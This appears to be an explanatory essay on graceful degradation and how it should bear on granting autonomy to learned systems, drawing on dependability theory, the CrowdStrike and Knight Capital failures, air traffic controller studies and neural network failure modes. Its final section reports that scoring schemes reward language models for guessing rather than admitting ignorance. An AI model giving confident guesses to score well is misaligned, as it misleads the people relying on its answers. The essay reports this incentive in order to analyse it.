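# Graceful degradation as a condition for granting autonomy to learned systems

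## What graceful degradation means

A system degrades gracefully if, when something goes wrong, it loses service gradually, visibly and within limits, and can return to full service afterwards. Engineers have used the term for databases, lifts and communications networks, and in the 1980s some researchers claimed that neural networks degrade gracefully. Organisations now hand work to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules that a programmer wrote, and someone has to decide how much such a system may do without a person's approval.

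Suppose two systems pay invoices, and each fails on 20 in every 1,000, an error rate of 2 per cent. The first stops at those 20 without paying them and alerts a clerk, who deals with them by hand. The second pays all 1,000, 20 of them in the wrong amount, and reports nothing unusual, so a clerk would have to check all 1,000 to find the errors. An average error rate hides that difference. The question is whether the amount a learned system may do without human approval should depend on how it fails as well as how often.

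### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. For example, a programmer's mistake in a currency conversion is a fault, which lies dormant until the first foreign invoice arrives. The wrong sum then held in memory is an error. The system fails only when the payment goes out, so if the supplier cancels the invoice first, there is no failure. The wrong payment may in turn act as a fault in the supplier's accounts.

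Avizienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe the intended function. This matters for learned systems, which people often deploy without a full specification.

A system can fail partially and run in a degraded mode, such as slow, limited or emergency service, in which users still get part of what they need. A fallback is whatever takes over when normal operation cannot continue, whether a degraded mode, a safe state or a person.

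### The degradation curve and the brittleness ratio

A degradation curve shows how a system's performance changes as some stress increases, such as noise in its input, the number of broken tools or the length of a task. When the stress is task length, the curve depends heavily on per-step reliability, the probability that the system does one step of a multi-step task correctly. A cliff is a stretch of the curve where performance drops a lot with a little more stress. Whoever approves a system states its operating conditions, the range of inputs, tools, tasks and surroundings that the approval covers. They would also like to know how far beyond that range the cliff lies.

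Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, in *Brittle System Analysis* (1999), tried to quantify how gracefully a system degrades, using terms from materials science. On a graph of performance against stress, they call the area under the curve within tolerance hardness (H) and the area under it beyond tolerance ductility (D). Brittleness is H divided by D. Suppose tolerance runs from 0 to 10 units of stress. System A performs at 100 throughout that range and then drops in a straight line to zero at 11, so its H is 1,000, its D is 50 and its brittleness is 20. System B performs at 80 within tolerance and then drops in a straight line to zero at 20, so its H is 800, its D is 400 and its brittleness is 2.

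Which is better depends on how often the stress goes out of range. Bush and colleagues give a formula for overall worth:

Utility = P(within tolerance) × H × U(normal) + P(beyond tolerance) × D × U(robust)

The two U terms are the values a user places on performance inside and outside normal operation. With both set to 1, System A is the better choice if the stress stays within tolerance more than about 64 per cent of the time. For a user who values performance outside normal operation ten times as highly as performance inside it, as a hospital might with its power supply, B is better unless that share exceeds about 95 per cent.

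The ratio compares areas, so it ignores the shape of the decline. A system that drops from 80 to 40 at the edge of tolerance, holds there for ten units and then collapses has the same H and D as System B, and so the same brittleness, although it has two sudden drops and B has none. A designer can also make a system score as less brittle by making its normal performance worse. Bush and colleagues have separate terms for degradation that reverses and degradation from which the system cannot recover, by analogy with elastic and plastic strain in metals, but the ratio includes neither. It also omits the harm a wrong output would do and the chance that a person watching would notice a change.

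### The failure profile

A failure profile puts these missing things back. It has five parts: onset, visibility, severity, recovery and dependence between failures.

The degradation curve shows onset, which is how suddenly performance falls as stress increases. Performance is also worth plotting against time, because it can decline over months as the world or the system changes. A decline of this kind that produces no error message is called silent drift.

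Avizienis and colleagues divide failures by visibility into signalled ones, where a mechanism detects the loss and issues a warning, and unsignalled ones. The detector can itself fail by missing a loss or raising a false alarm. Many learned systems state their confidence in each output, which serves as a rough detector. It fails in cases of confident error, when a wrong output carries the same confidence as a right one. The usefulness of stated confidence depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the outputs the system gets right from those it gets wrong. An invoice system that attached 98 per cent confidence to every payment, and got 98 per cent of them right, would have perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the clerk would still have to check all 1,000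 invoices to find the errors.

Avizienis and colleagues grade the severity of a failure by comparing its harm with the benefit of correct service. A minor failure does about as much harm as correct service does good, while a catastrophic one does orders of magnitude more. Engineers usually set a maximum acceptable probability for each level of severity. A single error rate cannot express these limits, because a 2 per cent chance of overpaying by £5 and a 2 per cent chance of emptying the account give the same rate.

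Recovery ranges from an automatic restart to a long repair. For a system that acts on the world, recovery also has to address the effects of its past actions, such as payments, which a restart does not reverse.

A second check helps less the more often it fails on the same cases as the first. If two checkers each miss one bad payment in 100, and their misses are independent, a bad payment gets past both once in 10,000 times. If they are copies of one program with the same flaw, it gets past both once in 100 times. *Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) lists ordinary examples of such common-mode failures: a software bug on machines that all run the same code, a manufacturing defect in a large batch of disks, and a power cut.

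### Choosing in advance what to give up

A designer may want to specify in advance which lapses are tolerable. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) offers a method for this, the relaxation lattice. A specification is the set of behaviours that the designer allows. The designer lists constraints that the system should satisfy, some of which it can satisfy only under certain conditions in its environment, such as when machines are running or messages arrive on time. Each combination of constraints has its own specification. The more constraints are in force, the fewer behaviours the specification permits, and with all of them in force the system meets its preferred specification. When a change in the environment makes one constraint impossible to keep, the system moves to the specification for the remaining constraints, which permits some extra behaviours that Herlihy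 and Wing describe as "undesired but tolerated". In mathematics, a "lattice" is an ordering in which any two members have a nearest common member above them and another below, even if neither of the two ranks above the other.

A shared queue makes this concrete. Five machines each hold a copy of a list of jobs, and whoever takes a job should get the oldest. To add a job, a client writes it to at least three machines. To take one, a worker reads three machines, picks the oldest job that none of them lists as taken, and records the removal on three. Any two groups of three machines out of five have at least one machine in common, so two constraints hold:

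- A: every removal reads at least one machine that lists each job added earlier.
- B: every removal reads at least one machine that records each earlier removal.

Now a network fault cuts two machines off from the other three. Clients on the smaller side cannot reach three machines, and under the strict rules they can add nothing. The designer could let them write new jobs to the two machines they can reach, which gives up A and keeps B. A worker on the larger side then misses a job that arrived on the smaller side at 9:00, and takes one from 9:05 instead. The order is wrong, but nobody does any job twice, and the 9:00 job turns up once the network is whole again and the machines have exchanged their lists. With two constraints, the lattice has four members:

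| Constraints in force | What the queue may do |
|---|---|
| A and B | Return the oldest waiting job, once |
| B only | Pass over an older job, but never return a job twice |
| A only | Return a job twice, but never pass over a waiting one |
| Neither | Pass over jobs and repeat them |

Neither "A only" nor "B only" is weaker than the other, and the choice between them depends on the work. Printing a report twice does little harm, but paying an invoice twice is harmful, so a payment queue should give up order before it allows duplicates.

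But a queue that may remove items out of order, with no limit on how far, guarantees its users very little. *Quantitative Relaxation of Concurrent Data Structures* (Henzinger, Kirsch and colleagues, 2013) sets a limit by assigning a number to each step that the strict specification would forbid. For a removal, this can be the number of items skipped. If that number may not exceed k for any removal, setting k to zero gives the strict queue, and each larger k permits everything the smaller ones did and more. The aim was speed, and on a 40-core server, a stack (a list from which the newest item is removed first) with k set to 80 ran up to eight times as fast as the best strict stacks. With the same bound, users of a damaged queue would know how far out of order its removals could be.

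Shelton and Koopman (2002) object in *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation* that the lattice grows exponentially with the number of constraints, and that the designer must choose a response for every point. Ten constraints give 1,024 specifications and thirty give more than a billion. Using a lift as their example, they propose dividing a system of n components into groups of about k and analysing each group separately, which cuts the number of configurations from 2ⁿ to roughly (n/k) × 2ᵏ. For 100 components in groups of ten, that means about 10,000 cases instead of about 10³⁰. The saving depends on the subsystems being largely independent, which the designer of a lift can arrange.

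### Surprise

Even a complete lattice covers only the problems that somebody thought to list. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how organisations cope with emergencies, describes a different property in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016). He calls it graceful extensibility, a system's ability to "extend its capacity to adapt when surprise events challenge its boundaries". By surprise he means an event that does not fit the model people used to build and run the system, not a rare event that the model includes. In his example, an emergency department responds to a mass-casualty event by bringing in other resources, changing who does what and reordering its priorities, rather than by switching to a smaller version of its usual service.

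A planned reduced mode gives up part of the service in a way that a designer has chosen and tested in advance. Extensibility means working in a new way at the edge of competence, and an organisation prepares for it by keeping some capacity spare. Woods proposes measuring how close the organisation is to saturation, the point at which current demands have used up its room for manoeuvre. A hospital with every bed full may be performing very well by its usual measures and still have no room for another patient.

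Woods's evidence is mostly case studies from hospitals, military history and the running of large computer services. They explain why one organisation coped and another did not, but it is hard to see how to turn them into a number that could be reported alongside an error rate before a system is deployed. Woods also holds that "systems as designed and operated are more brittle than stakeholders realize", and that people in various roles compensate by spotting bottlenecks early and filling gaps. A learned system that replaces those people, and that has only its planned modes, may remove a capacity that nobody had written down as part of the job.

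### Neighbouring ideas

Fault tolerance means avoiding failures even when faults are present. It maintains full service up to some assumed number of faults. A store with three copies of a file can lose two and still return the file, but if it loses the third, the file is gone entirely. Zhou and colleagues present graceful degradation as the complement to fault tolerance, a plan for what happens when faults exceed the assumed number. In their design, the store keeps old versions of all its data and returns an earlier, consistent state when the latest version is missing.

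Zhou and colleagues illustrate graceful degradation with an archive of source code. It holds January and March versions of the package perl, and February and April versions of python. The March perl is lost. The strictest rule returns the archive to its February state, with the January perl and the February python. A looser rule returns the January perl with the April python, which loses less, but those two versions were never current together, and the April python might need something in the missing perl. Zhou and colleagues call the number of updates missing from a returned state its degradation degree, which is usually higher under stronger guarantees. They also reject returning the newest surviving copy of each item, because that can show half of an update as if it were the whole, so a system that merely keeps running does not necessarily degrade gracefully.

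Some theorists use the term more narrowly. *Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory* (1993) calls a construction gracefully degrading if it fails only in the way its components do, even when more of them fail than it can tolerate. If its components only crash, the construction may crash too, but it will not give wrong answers.

Fail-stop behaviour is a simpler safeguard in which a faulty system halts detectably and produces no further output. The failure is easy to see, and for invoices it does little harm. However, it is not gradual, and halting is itself harmful when people need the service continuously, as with a ventilator. A service can also degrade gracefully overall while using fail-stop behaviour on individual cases. The halting invoice system does this by stopping on each of its 20 bad cases and processing the other 980.

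A graceful decline, in the sense used here, must be visible as well as smooth. Suppose that the silent invoice system handles 1,000 invoices a week, and that dust on a scanner lowers its accuracy from 98 per cent by one percentage point a week. After ten weeks the system has made 750 wrong payments, and its outputs look the same as in the first week. If the scanner had instead broken on the first morning and halted the system, the firm would have lost a day but made no wrong payments.

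### Autonomy levels

An autonomy level sets which actions a system may take without prior human approval, and within what limits. The invoice system might pay known suppliers up to £500 on its own, hold larger payments for a clerk, and have no power to add suppliers. Avizienis and colleagues do not discuss autonomy levels, but their account of trust applies well to them. They define trust as "accepted dependence", and measure one party's trust in another by how little it provides for tolerating the other's failures. Raising an autonomy level removes one such provision, review by a person before the system acts. A clerk who checks every payment can catch an unsignalled failure. Without the clerk, only the system's own warnings, the limits on its actions, or a later audit can catch a failure or contain the damage.

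## How conventional software and human operators fail

A learned system usually takes over work from a conventional program or a person, so anyone judging how it fails needs to know how programs and people fail. Good evidence supports the common assumption that software breaks abruptly and people get worse gradually, but both parts of it have important exceptions.

### Why programs have cliffs

In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for a planned missile defence system. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why he thought nobody could ever have confidence in the system's software. Part of his argument applies to all large programs. An analog device, such as an amplifier, responds to a small change in input with a small change in output, as long as its components stay within their normal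 range. An engineer can therefore measure it at several points and work out what it does between them. The weblog Wordyard (2007) gives the example of a radio's volume knob. Someone who knows how loud the radio is at two settings can predict the volume at any setting in between.

A program that works on two inputs may still fail on an input between them. It moves between separate states by following rules, and two almost identical inputs can trigger different rules. For example, a payment program may work on 28 February and 1 March but fail on 29 February because the programmer forgot about leap years. One wrong bit (a single 0 or 1 in memory) can also have a large effect. If the program stores £500 as a binary whole number, changing the lowest bit gives £501, but changing the bit fourteen places higher gives £16,884.

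Testers also cannot try every case. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 1.1 trillion combinations, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 35 years. Computer chips have enormous numbers of states too, but Parnas points out that they consist largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each small circuit completely. Software rarely has such a repetitive structure. Dividing a program into small modules helps, because a programmer can analyse each one fully, but the modules can still interact in ways that nobody foresaw.

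Parnas draws the contrast a little too sharply. A continuous curve can still be very steep, and a steel beam that bends slightly under each extra load will eventually snap. Many programs are also smooth over most of their range. For example, a program that pays invoices will pay slightly the wrong amount if the total is slightly wrong. In practice, though, an engineer who knows the beam's material can estimate where it will snap, while a tester usually has no formula for finding where a small change in a program's input will cause a large change in its output.

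On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template for attack-detection rules that the company had released in February. The template defined 21 input fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never needed to read the missing value. A rule in the July update required a particular value there. The program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and the whole computer crashed.

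The template had passed 12 automated test cases and a stress test, and the first few sets of live rules had worked. But all of these used the wildcard in the last field, so more tests of the same kind would not have found the fault. A test with a specific value in that field could have exposed it.

### Repeatable, traceable and loud failures

A program that starts in the same state and receives the same input normally does the same thing again, so an engineer can reproduce a failure, change one thing and see whether the failure goes away. Failures also leave traces. In the CrowdStrike crash, the memory record from one machine showed which instruction had failed and which address it had tried to read. CrowdStrike wrote a check for mismatched field counts that day, and within six days had added another that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. A company can then send such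 corrections to every copy of the program.

A program's behaviour is not always easy to repeat, however. When a program responds to several outside events at once, its behaviour can depend on their exact order, which engineers may struggle to recreate. Parnas mentions a space shuttle flight that could not start because the wrong combination of sequences had occurred in its computers.

Programmers can also make failures loud, meaning hard to miss. One way is an assertion, a line of code that checks a condition that should always be true and stops the program if it is false. An assertion might check that the list has at least 21 items, or that the program has not bought more shares than the customer ordered. Assertions give a program fail-stop behaviour only for the conditions its programmers thought to write down.

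A graceful failure also limits how much stops working. The CrowdStrike crash was impossible to miss, but it was not graceful. The faulty code ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so one bad rule disabled the entire computer. With the new check, the program can reject the bad read while the computer keeps running. CrowdStrike also began releasing new rules to small groups of machines before larger ones. A staged release is one of the few ways to prevent identical copies of a program from all failing together.

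### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

By contrast, a program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, went wrong and kept running. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the agency's findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

Knight's order router split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg counted the shares bought so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete, but this caused no harm while the function was unused.

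In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, staff copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and no second person checked the work.

On the morning of 1 August, some early orders produced an error. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused marker switched on the old function, which sent out orders without stopping.

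Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limit and fell behind under the volume of trades. While the router was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

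By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and sold short about $3.15 billion more. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million per minute of the failure. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

An error rate would capture very little of this. Seven of the eight servers had the correct code at first, and only 212 orders set off the runaway trading. The loss was so large because nothing limited what one mishandled order could do. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Deleting the old code afterwards could not undo the trades, but such a check could have stopped the router after the first few excess ones.

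Parnas had seen "fail-soft" software, which keeps running in a reduced form after a fault, succeed only under four conditions. Past experience had to show which failures were likely. The failures had to be rare and independent of each other. The system needed spare capacity, and a missed deadline had to have no lasting effects. Knight met few of these conditions. Nobody had anticipated the failure, the attempted repair gave all eight servers the same defect, and every minute of delay caused more unwanted trades.

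### Software that fails silently

The e-mails at Knight were a warning that someone could have read, but some software failures give no warning. In October 2011, nine months before the router failure, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test using made-up market data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using the test data to generate automatic price quotes. No program crashed, and every program ran as written. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data, and it responded by fixing that one mistake instead of asking what else could send wrong orders.

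In a related problem, called silent data corruption, a processor or disk returns a wrong value without reporting an error. In another, called gray failure, a component passes its health checks but fails the people or programs that depend on it. For example, a server might respond to a health check within a millisecond but take a minute to respond to a customer. The Knight router's failure was somewhat similar, in that another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

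Different silent faults need different checks. To catch corruption, a program can store a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, and recalculate it later to see whether the data has changed. A checksum would not have helped Knight in October 2011, because the test data was intact. Knight needed a check on the data's date or source. Programmers therefore have to make conventional software report its faults, one kind at a time, and a program without those checks can give wrong answers for as long as a badly designed learned system can.

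### Twelve air traffic controllers

A skilled person may notice that something is wrong even when no alarm sounds. Air traffic control is a good place to study this because controllers have to keep aircraft apart whatever happens to their equipment or the weather. *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems* reports a NASA study in which Edwards and Lee interviewed 12 retired controllers from California with an average of 27 years' experience. In the first hour, each controller described how they had dealt with past difficulties. In the second, each imagined controlling an area with 20 aircraft under four conditions: a normal day, a failure of datalink (which sends controllers' instructions to the cockpit as text), a large thunderstorm, and the storm and the failure together.

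The controllers regarded a single problem as part of the job and worried more about several at once. One compared the work to juggling, with new balls arriving until the juggler drops one. Another said that decline "never seems to be linear" and speeds up as problems accumulate. In their experience, small problems that built up caused trouble more often than a dramatic event such as the loss of all radar.

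Suppose a controller can do 60 minutes of work in an hour, and ordinary traffic takes 40. A storm adds 15 minutes of work, and so does an equipment failure. The controller can keep up with either one, since the total is only 55 minutes. If both happen, the total is 70, and the controller falls another ten minutes behind every hour, even though the second problem added no more work than the first.

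Problems can also make each other worse. Several controllers said that datalink would be inadequate in a storm, because they would need to talk to pilots directly. The tool would still run and no indicator would show a fault, but it would no longer save them work. Edwards and Lee call this "functional failure", and it resembles a gray failure in software. It is especially dangerous if managers have allowed more traffic because the tool normally makes the extra traffic manageable.

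The amount of warning controllers had also mattered. Supervisors could start planning for a forecast storm a day ahead, but when equipment failed suddenly, controllers had to make a new plan while still handling traffic.

When demand rose, the controllers used strategies that gave them more time or space. They might first put aircraft at different altitudes, which needs little monitoring afterwards. If that was not possible, they turned aircraft onto different headings, or adjusted their speeds and the distances between them. They could also borrow airspace from a neighbouring controller and, as a last resort, have flights held on the ground. Each step delays flights to keep aircraft apart, much as the damaged queue in Herlihy and Wing's approach gives up strict order to avoid doing a job twice. But controllers choose the steps as events unfold, and most learned how from experience instead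 of formal training.

In slides from the same study, *The influence of mental workload in causes of system degradation*, Edwards and Lee note that thinking of such a strategy and carrying it out both add to a controller's workload. A controller who acts early has the capacity for this extra work, but one who waits until they are already busy may be unable to take the steps that would reduce the load. This is one way a gradual decline could turn into a sudden failure.

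The study supports this account only in part. Its participants were volunteers recalling their careers, and people who had lasted decades in the job may have coped better than most. The researchers did not measure their performance, so the remark about linearity is an impression. *The Human Performance Envelope* (Edwards, 2017) reports tests of former controllers in a simulator. The results suggest that workload and awareness of the traffic may combine to affect performance, although the effect may depend on context and on how much automation the controllers have.

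### The human performance envelope

The human performance envelope is the range of conditions within which a person can work safely. Researchers use it to study how factors such as workload, fatigue, stress and teamwork act together, since a workload that is easy for a rested air traffic controller may be too much for a tired one. In *Working on the edge of performance*, Edwards and Kirwan warn of a "performance precipice" at the edge of the envelope. Beyond it, controllers may "lose the picture", meaning they no longer know where the aircraft are or what each will do next.

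Edwards and Kirwan interviewed 23 air traffic controllers at a centre in Maastricht about what happens before a controller loses control. As demand rises, controllers first feel some discomfort but still perform well. Then they begin to fall behind. They plan fewer minutes ahead, have no backup plan, and are surprised by calls from pilots. They may speak louder and faster. Tired controllers speak more slowly, mix up call signs and make many small mistakes. The controllers said that these signs appear before they lose control, not only afterward. A program with a hidden fault, like the one at CrowdStrike, may fail without any such warning.

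Controllers watch for these signs in themselves and in each other. A controller who notices they are tired may leave more space between aircraft and choose simpler solutions. A colleague who notices may double-check the tired controller's instructions or deal with problems before they reach that controller. This kind of decline is often recoverable, and even a controller who has fallen behind can sometimes catch up.

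But the same efforts can hide the decline. A tired controller who works harder may make no more mistakes than usual even as their reserve capacity shrinks. Someone who only counted errors would see steady performance and then a sudden drop, though a colleague who knew the signs of strain could see it coming. Woods's hospital with every bed full is in a similar position.

### When people do not degrade gracefully

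People therefore degrade gracefully only when demand rises slowly enough for someone to notice and that person has enough time, space or help to respond. The interviews also contain many examples of what happens when these conditions aren't met.

A controller's weakest point is awareness. Controllers who fixate on one side of the screen can forget an aircraft on the other. The Maastricht controllers reported that they lost their mental picture of the traffic gradually when it was heavy but more quickly when it was light, because they relaxed. In one case, two controllers working together forgot the same aircraft. A second controller is a useful check only while paying attention, and a quiet shift can make both inattentive at once. Some controllers had learned to treat confidence as a warning. One reported paying extra attention whenever he or she noticed the thought that everything was going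 fine.

Fatigue makes operators worse at their work and less able to catch their own mistakes. In an experiment published in Nature in 1997, Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid kept volunteers awake and tested their hand-eye coordination. After 17 hours without sleep, the volunteers performed about as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 per cent, the legal limit for drivers in many countries. After 24 hours, they performed about as badly as people at 0.10 per cent. Air traffic controllers in Maastricht said that when they were tired they assumed more, missed what pilots said and sometimes failed to monitor their own exchanges with them.

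Sensors could in principle warn of a decline that people do not notice in themselves. Kirwan, Wies and colleagues (2019), in *Charting the Edges of Human Performance*, tested this with 30 airline first officers in flight simulators. In one experiment, ten of them flew a series of approaches while the researchers varied their workload, stress and awareness of the situation. The researchers raised workload with turbulence and late runway changes, and reduced awareness with poor visibility, a shifting wind and interference with a landing signal. The pilots' heart rates rose with workload, and the variation between heartbeats changed with both workload and stress, but the heart measurements showed no clear pattern when the researchers reduced awareness.

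A sensor may detect that a pilot is working too hard but miss that the pilot has misunderstood the situation. A calm pilot with a wrong picture may make confident errors that neither the pilot nor the sensor detects. In the simulator, six of ten first officers had difficulty understanding a technical failure and what it meant for the landing. In response, Kirwan and colleagues changed the cockpit display so that it ranked the failed systems by how serious the effects were and explained those effects. When they showed the new display to ten other first officers, all ten understood the failure better.

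## How neural networks fail

A neural network is a learned system made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by a number called a weight, adds the results, and sends on a signal that depends on the total. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the right ones. Large language models, which write text and code and now do many office tasks, are very large neural networks.

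Long before anyone considered granting neural networks autonomy, psychologists were arguing that these networks degrade gracefully. Their evidence was good, but it covered only some of the ways the networks fail.

### The connectionist claim

The idea of graceful degradation dates to the 1920s, when Karl Lashley presented data suggesting that a brain's performance declines gracefully, depending only on the amount of damage. According to Thomas and McClelland's *Connectionist models of cognition*, this at first discouraged researchers from explaining thought by what particular neurons do. In the 1980s David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues built networks with the same property and explained where it came from. Their approach, connectionism, treats knowledge as stored in the connections between units.

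*Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) describes a model that stores each memory as small changes to many weights. Each weight also contributes to many other memories, so losing one connection weakens many memories slightly and destroys none of them.

Spreading knowledge across many connections makes it less sensitive to random noise. Suppose a unit reaches the right answer by adding up 100 connections that contribute 1 each, and noise then shifts each contribution, typically by 0.5 in either direction. Much of the noise cancels out, so the total noise grows only with the square root of the number of connections and comes to about 5, against a signal of 100. If a single connection held the same knowledge, the noise would typically be 0.5 against a signal of 1.

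Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce*, added a random amount to every weight in NETtalk, a network that had learned to turn English text into speech sounds. Amounts between −0.5 and 0.5 had little effect, although the weights had an average magnitude of only 0.8, and larger amounts lowered accuracy gradually. After changes of up to 1.2 in either direction, the network relearned the task much faster than it had first learned it.

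*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) lists five ways to damage a network: cutting connections, removing units, adding noise to the weights, adding noise to the units' signals, and shrinking all the weights. In most of the models it examines, the choice of method made little difference. But in one network that named objects, noise in the weights harmed the naming of animals more than that of artefacts, while cutting connections harmed both. An average naming score could therefore fall smoothly while the score for one category fell much faster.

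Averaging can also make sudden failure look gradual. Random damage affects a network differently each time, so researchers repeat the test many times at each strength of damage and report the mean. If ten copies each collapsed suddenly at a different strength, their average would still decline gradually. Someone who relies on a single copy needs to see the individual curves too.

Connectionists also showed that networks tolerate incomplete or faulty inputs. A small network that McClelland built in 1981 held details of the members of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Entering "Shark" and "in his 20s" brought up Ken, the only match. If one of several details was wrong, the network still returned the person who matched best. This was the right person unless the error made someone else match better.

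That network had a separate unit for each gang member, so removing Ken's unit would have erased its information about Ken. It tolerated bad inputs but not damage. A network can also tolerate damage but not bad inputs, and this combination matters more for learned systems in use.

### Damage and unfamiliar inputs

Noise in the weights mostly cancels because it is unrelated to the task. An unfamiliar input, however, passes through undamaged connections, which may all push towards the same wrong answer because training did not adjust them for such inputs. In that case, having more connections does not help, since their errors add up instead of cancelling.

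NETtalk's networks were less accurate beyond the words they had trained on, even with every connection intact. One network got 95 per cent of speech sounds right on the 1,024 words of a child's conversation used in training, but 78 per cent on the next 439 words from the same child. Another got 98 per cent on the 1,000 most common English words and 77 per cent on a dictionary of about 20,000. Sejnowski and Rosenberg reasonably took these scores as evidence that the networks had learned general patterns of pronunciation instead of memorising words, but a user would still have seen accuracy fall by about 20 percentage points.

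The program would not have warned the user of an error, because it always chose the speech sound closest to the network's output, however poor the match. Many errors were mild, such as confusing the "th" of "thesis" with the "th" of "these", but the program spoke them the same way it spoke correct sounds.

Damage can produce the same kind of hidden error. Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a network to read words, then damaged it to imitate dyslexia caused by brain injury. Guest and colleagues describe how researchers explained the results by the stable states that such a network settles into. Damage distorts these states, so the network may settle on a wrong answer related to the right one. The experiments of the 1980s therefore provide good evidence of gradual onset and quick recovery after random damage, but little evidence about whether errors are visible.

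### Catastrophic forgetting

Further training also changes a network's weights, and it can do far more damage than random noise. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews the experiments that revealed this. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network 17 sums that involved adding one, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7, until it got them all right. They then taught it the sums that involved adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums had dropped to 20 per cent. After five more it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth round the network got none right.

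People usually forget more gradually than neural networks do. In an earlier experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs fairly gradually.

Storing many facts in the same weights helps a network tolerate damage, but it also makes the network prone to forgetting, because learning a new fact changes the weights that store the old ones. In the example of 100 connections, random changes of 0.5 partly cancel and shift the total by about 5. If training moves every connection by 0.5 in the same direction, the total shifts by 50. French uses the term "weight cliffs" for places where a small change in the weights ruins earlier learning.

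Forgetting is not always this severe. Some networks that appeared to have lost everything relearned the old material very quickly, so part of it must have survived. Networks that were first trained on a broad sample from a subject with consistent patterns forgot much less, because new examples resembled what they had already learned. By that reasoning, a large language model should lose less than a small network trained on only 17 sums. Mixing old examples with new ones also helps. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that alternating the two was the best way to teach NETtalk new words.

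Some animals may forget abruptly too. Rats that first learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and later after 8 seconds, took as long to relearn the 40-second delay as they had taken to learn the 8-second one. Rats that had learned both delays together could switch between them quickly.

When an organisation retrains a working network, often to correct a fault, the new version may fix that fault but fail on work that the old one did well. Only repeating the old tests would reveal this. A network with fixed weights cannot forget in this way.

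### Confident error

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. It computes a score for each category and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With two categories, the confidence in the leading one depends only on the gap between the scores:

Confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 per cent.

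In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that this calculation gives misleading results far from the training data. They studied a common kind of network whose units output zero when their total is negative and otherwise pass the total on unchanged. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region the scores change linearly. An input that moves steadily away from the training data eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the gap between the scores normally grows in proportion to the distance. As a result, confidence approaches 100 per cent in almost every direction.

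The percentage a network assigns to a category reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between the categories, and an input can be far from that boundary without resembling anything in the training data. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs must divide 100 per cent between the two even when the image is an X-ray.

The proof covers inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, but it does not directly apply to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum. But Hein and colleagues also found that networks made high-confidence predictions on random noise and on images from unrelated datasets. They reduced this problem by training networks to give low confidence on noise, so this kind of confident error depends partly on how a network is trained.

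*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) explains an additional reason that language models give confident wrong answers. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage.

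Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 100 questions where a guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right, a model that guesses scores about 10 and one that abstains scores zero. Developers who pick the version with the higher score will therefore pick the one that guesses.

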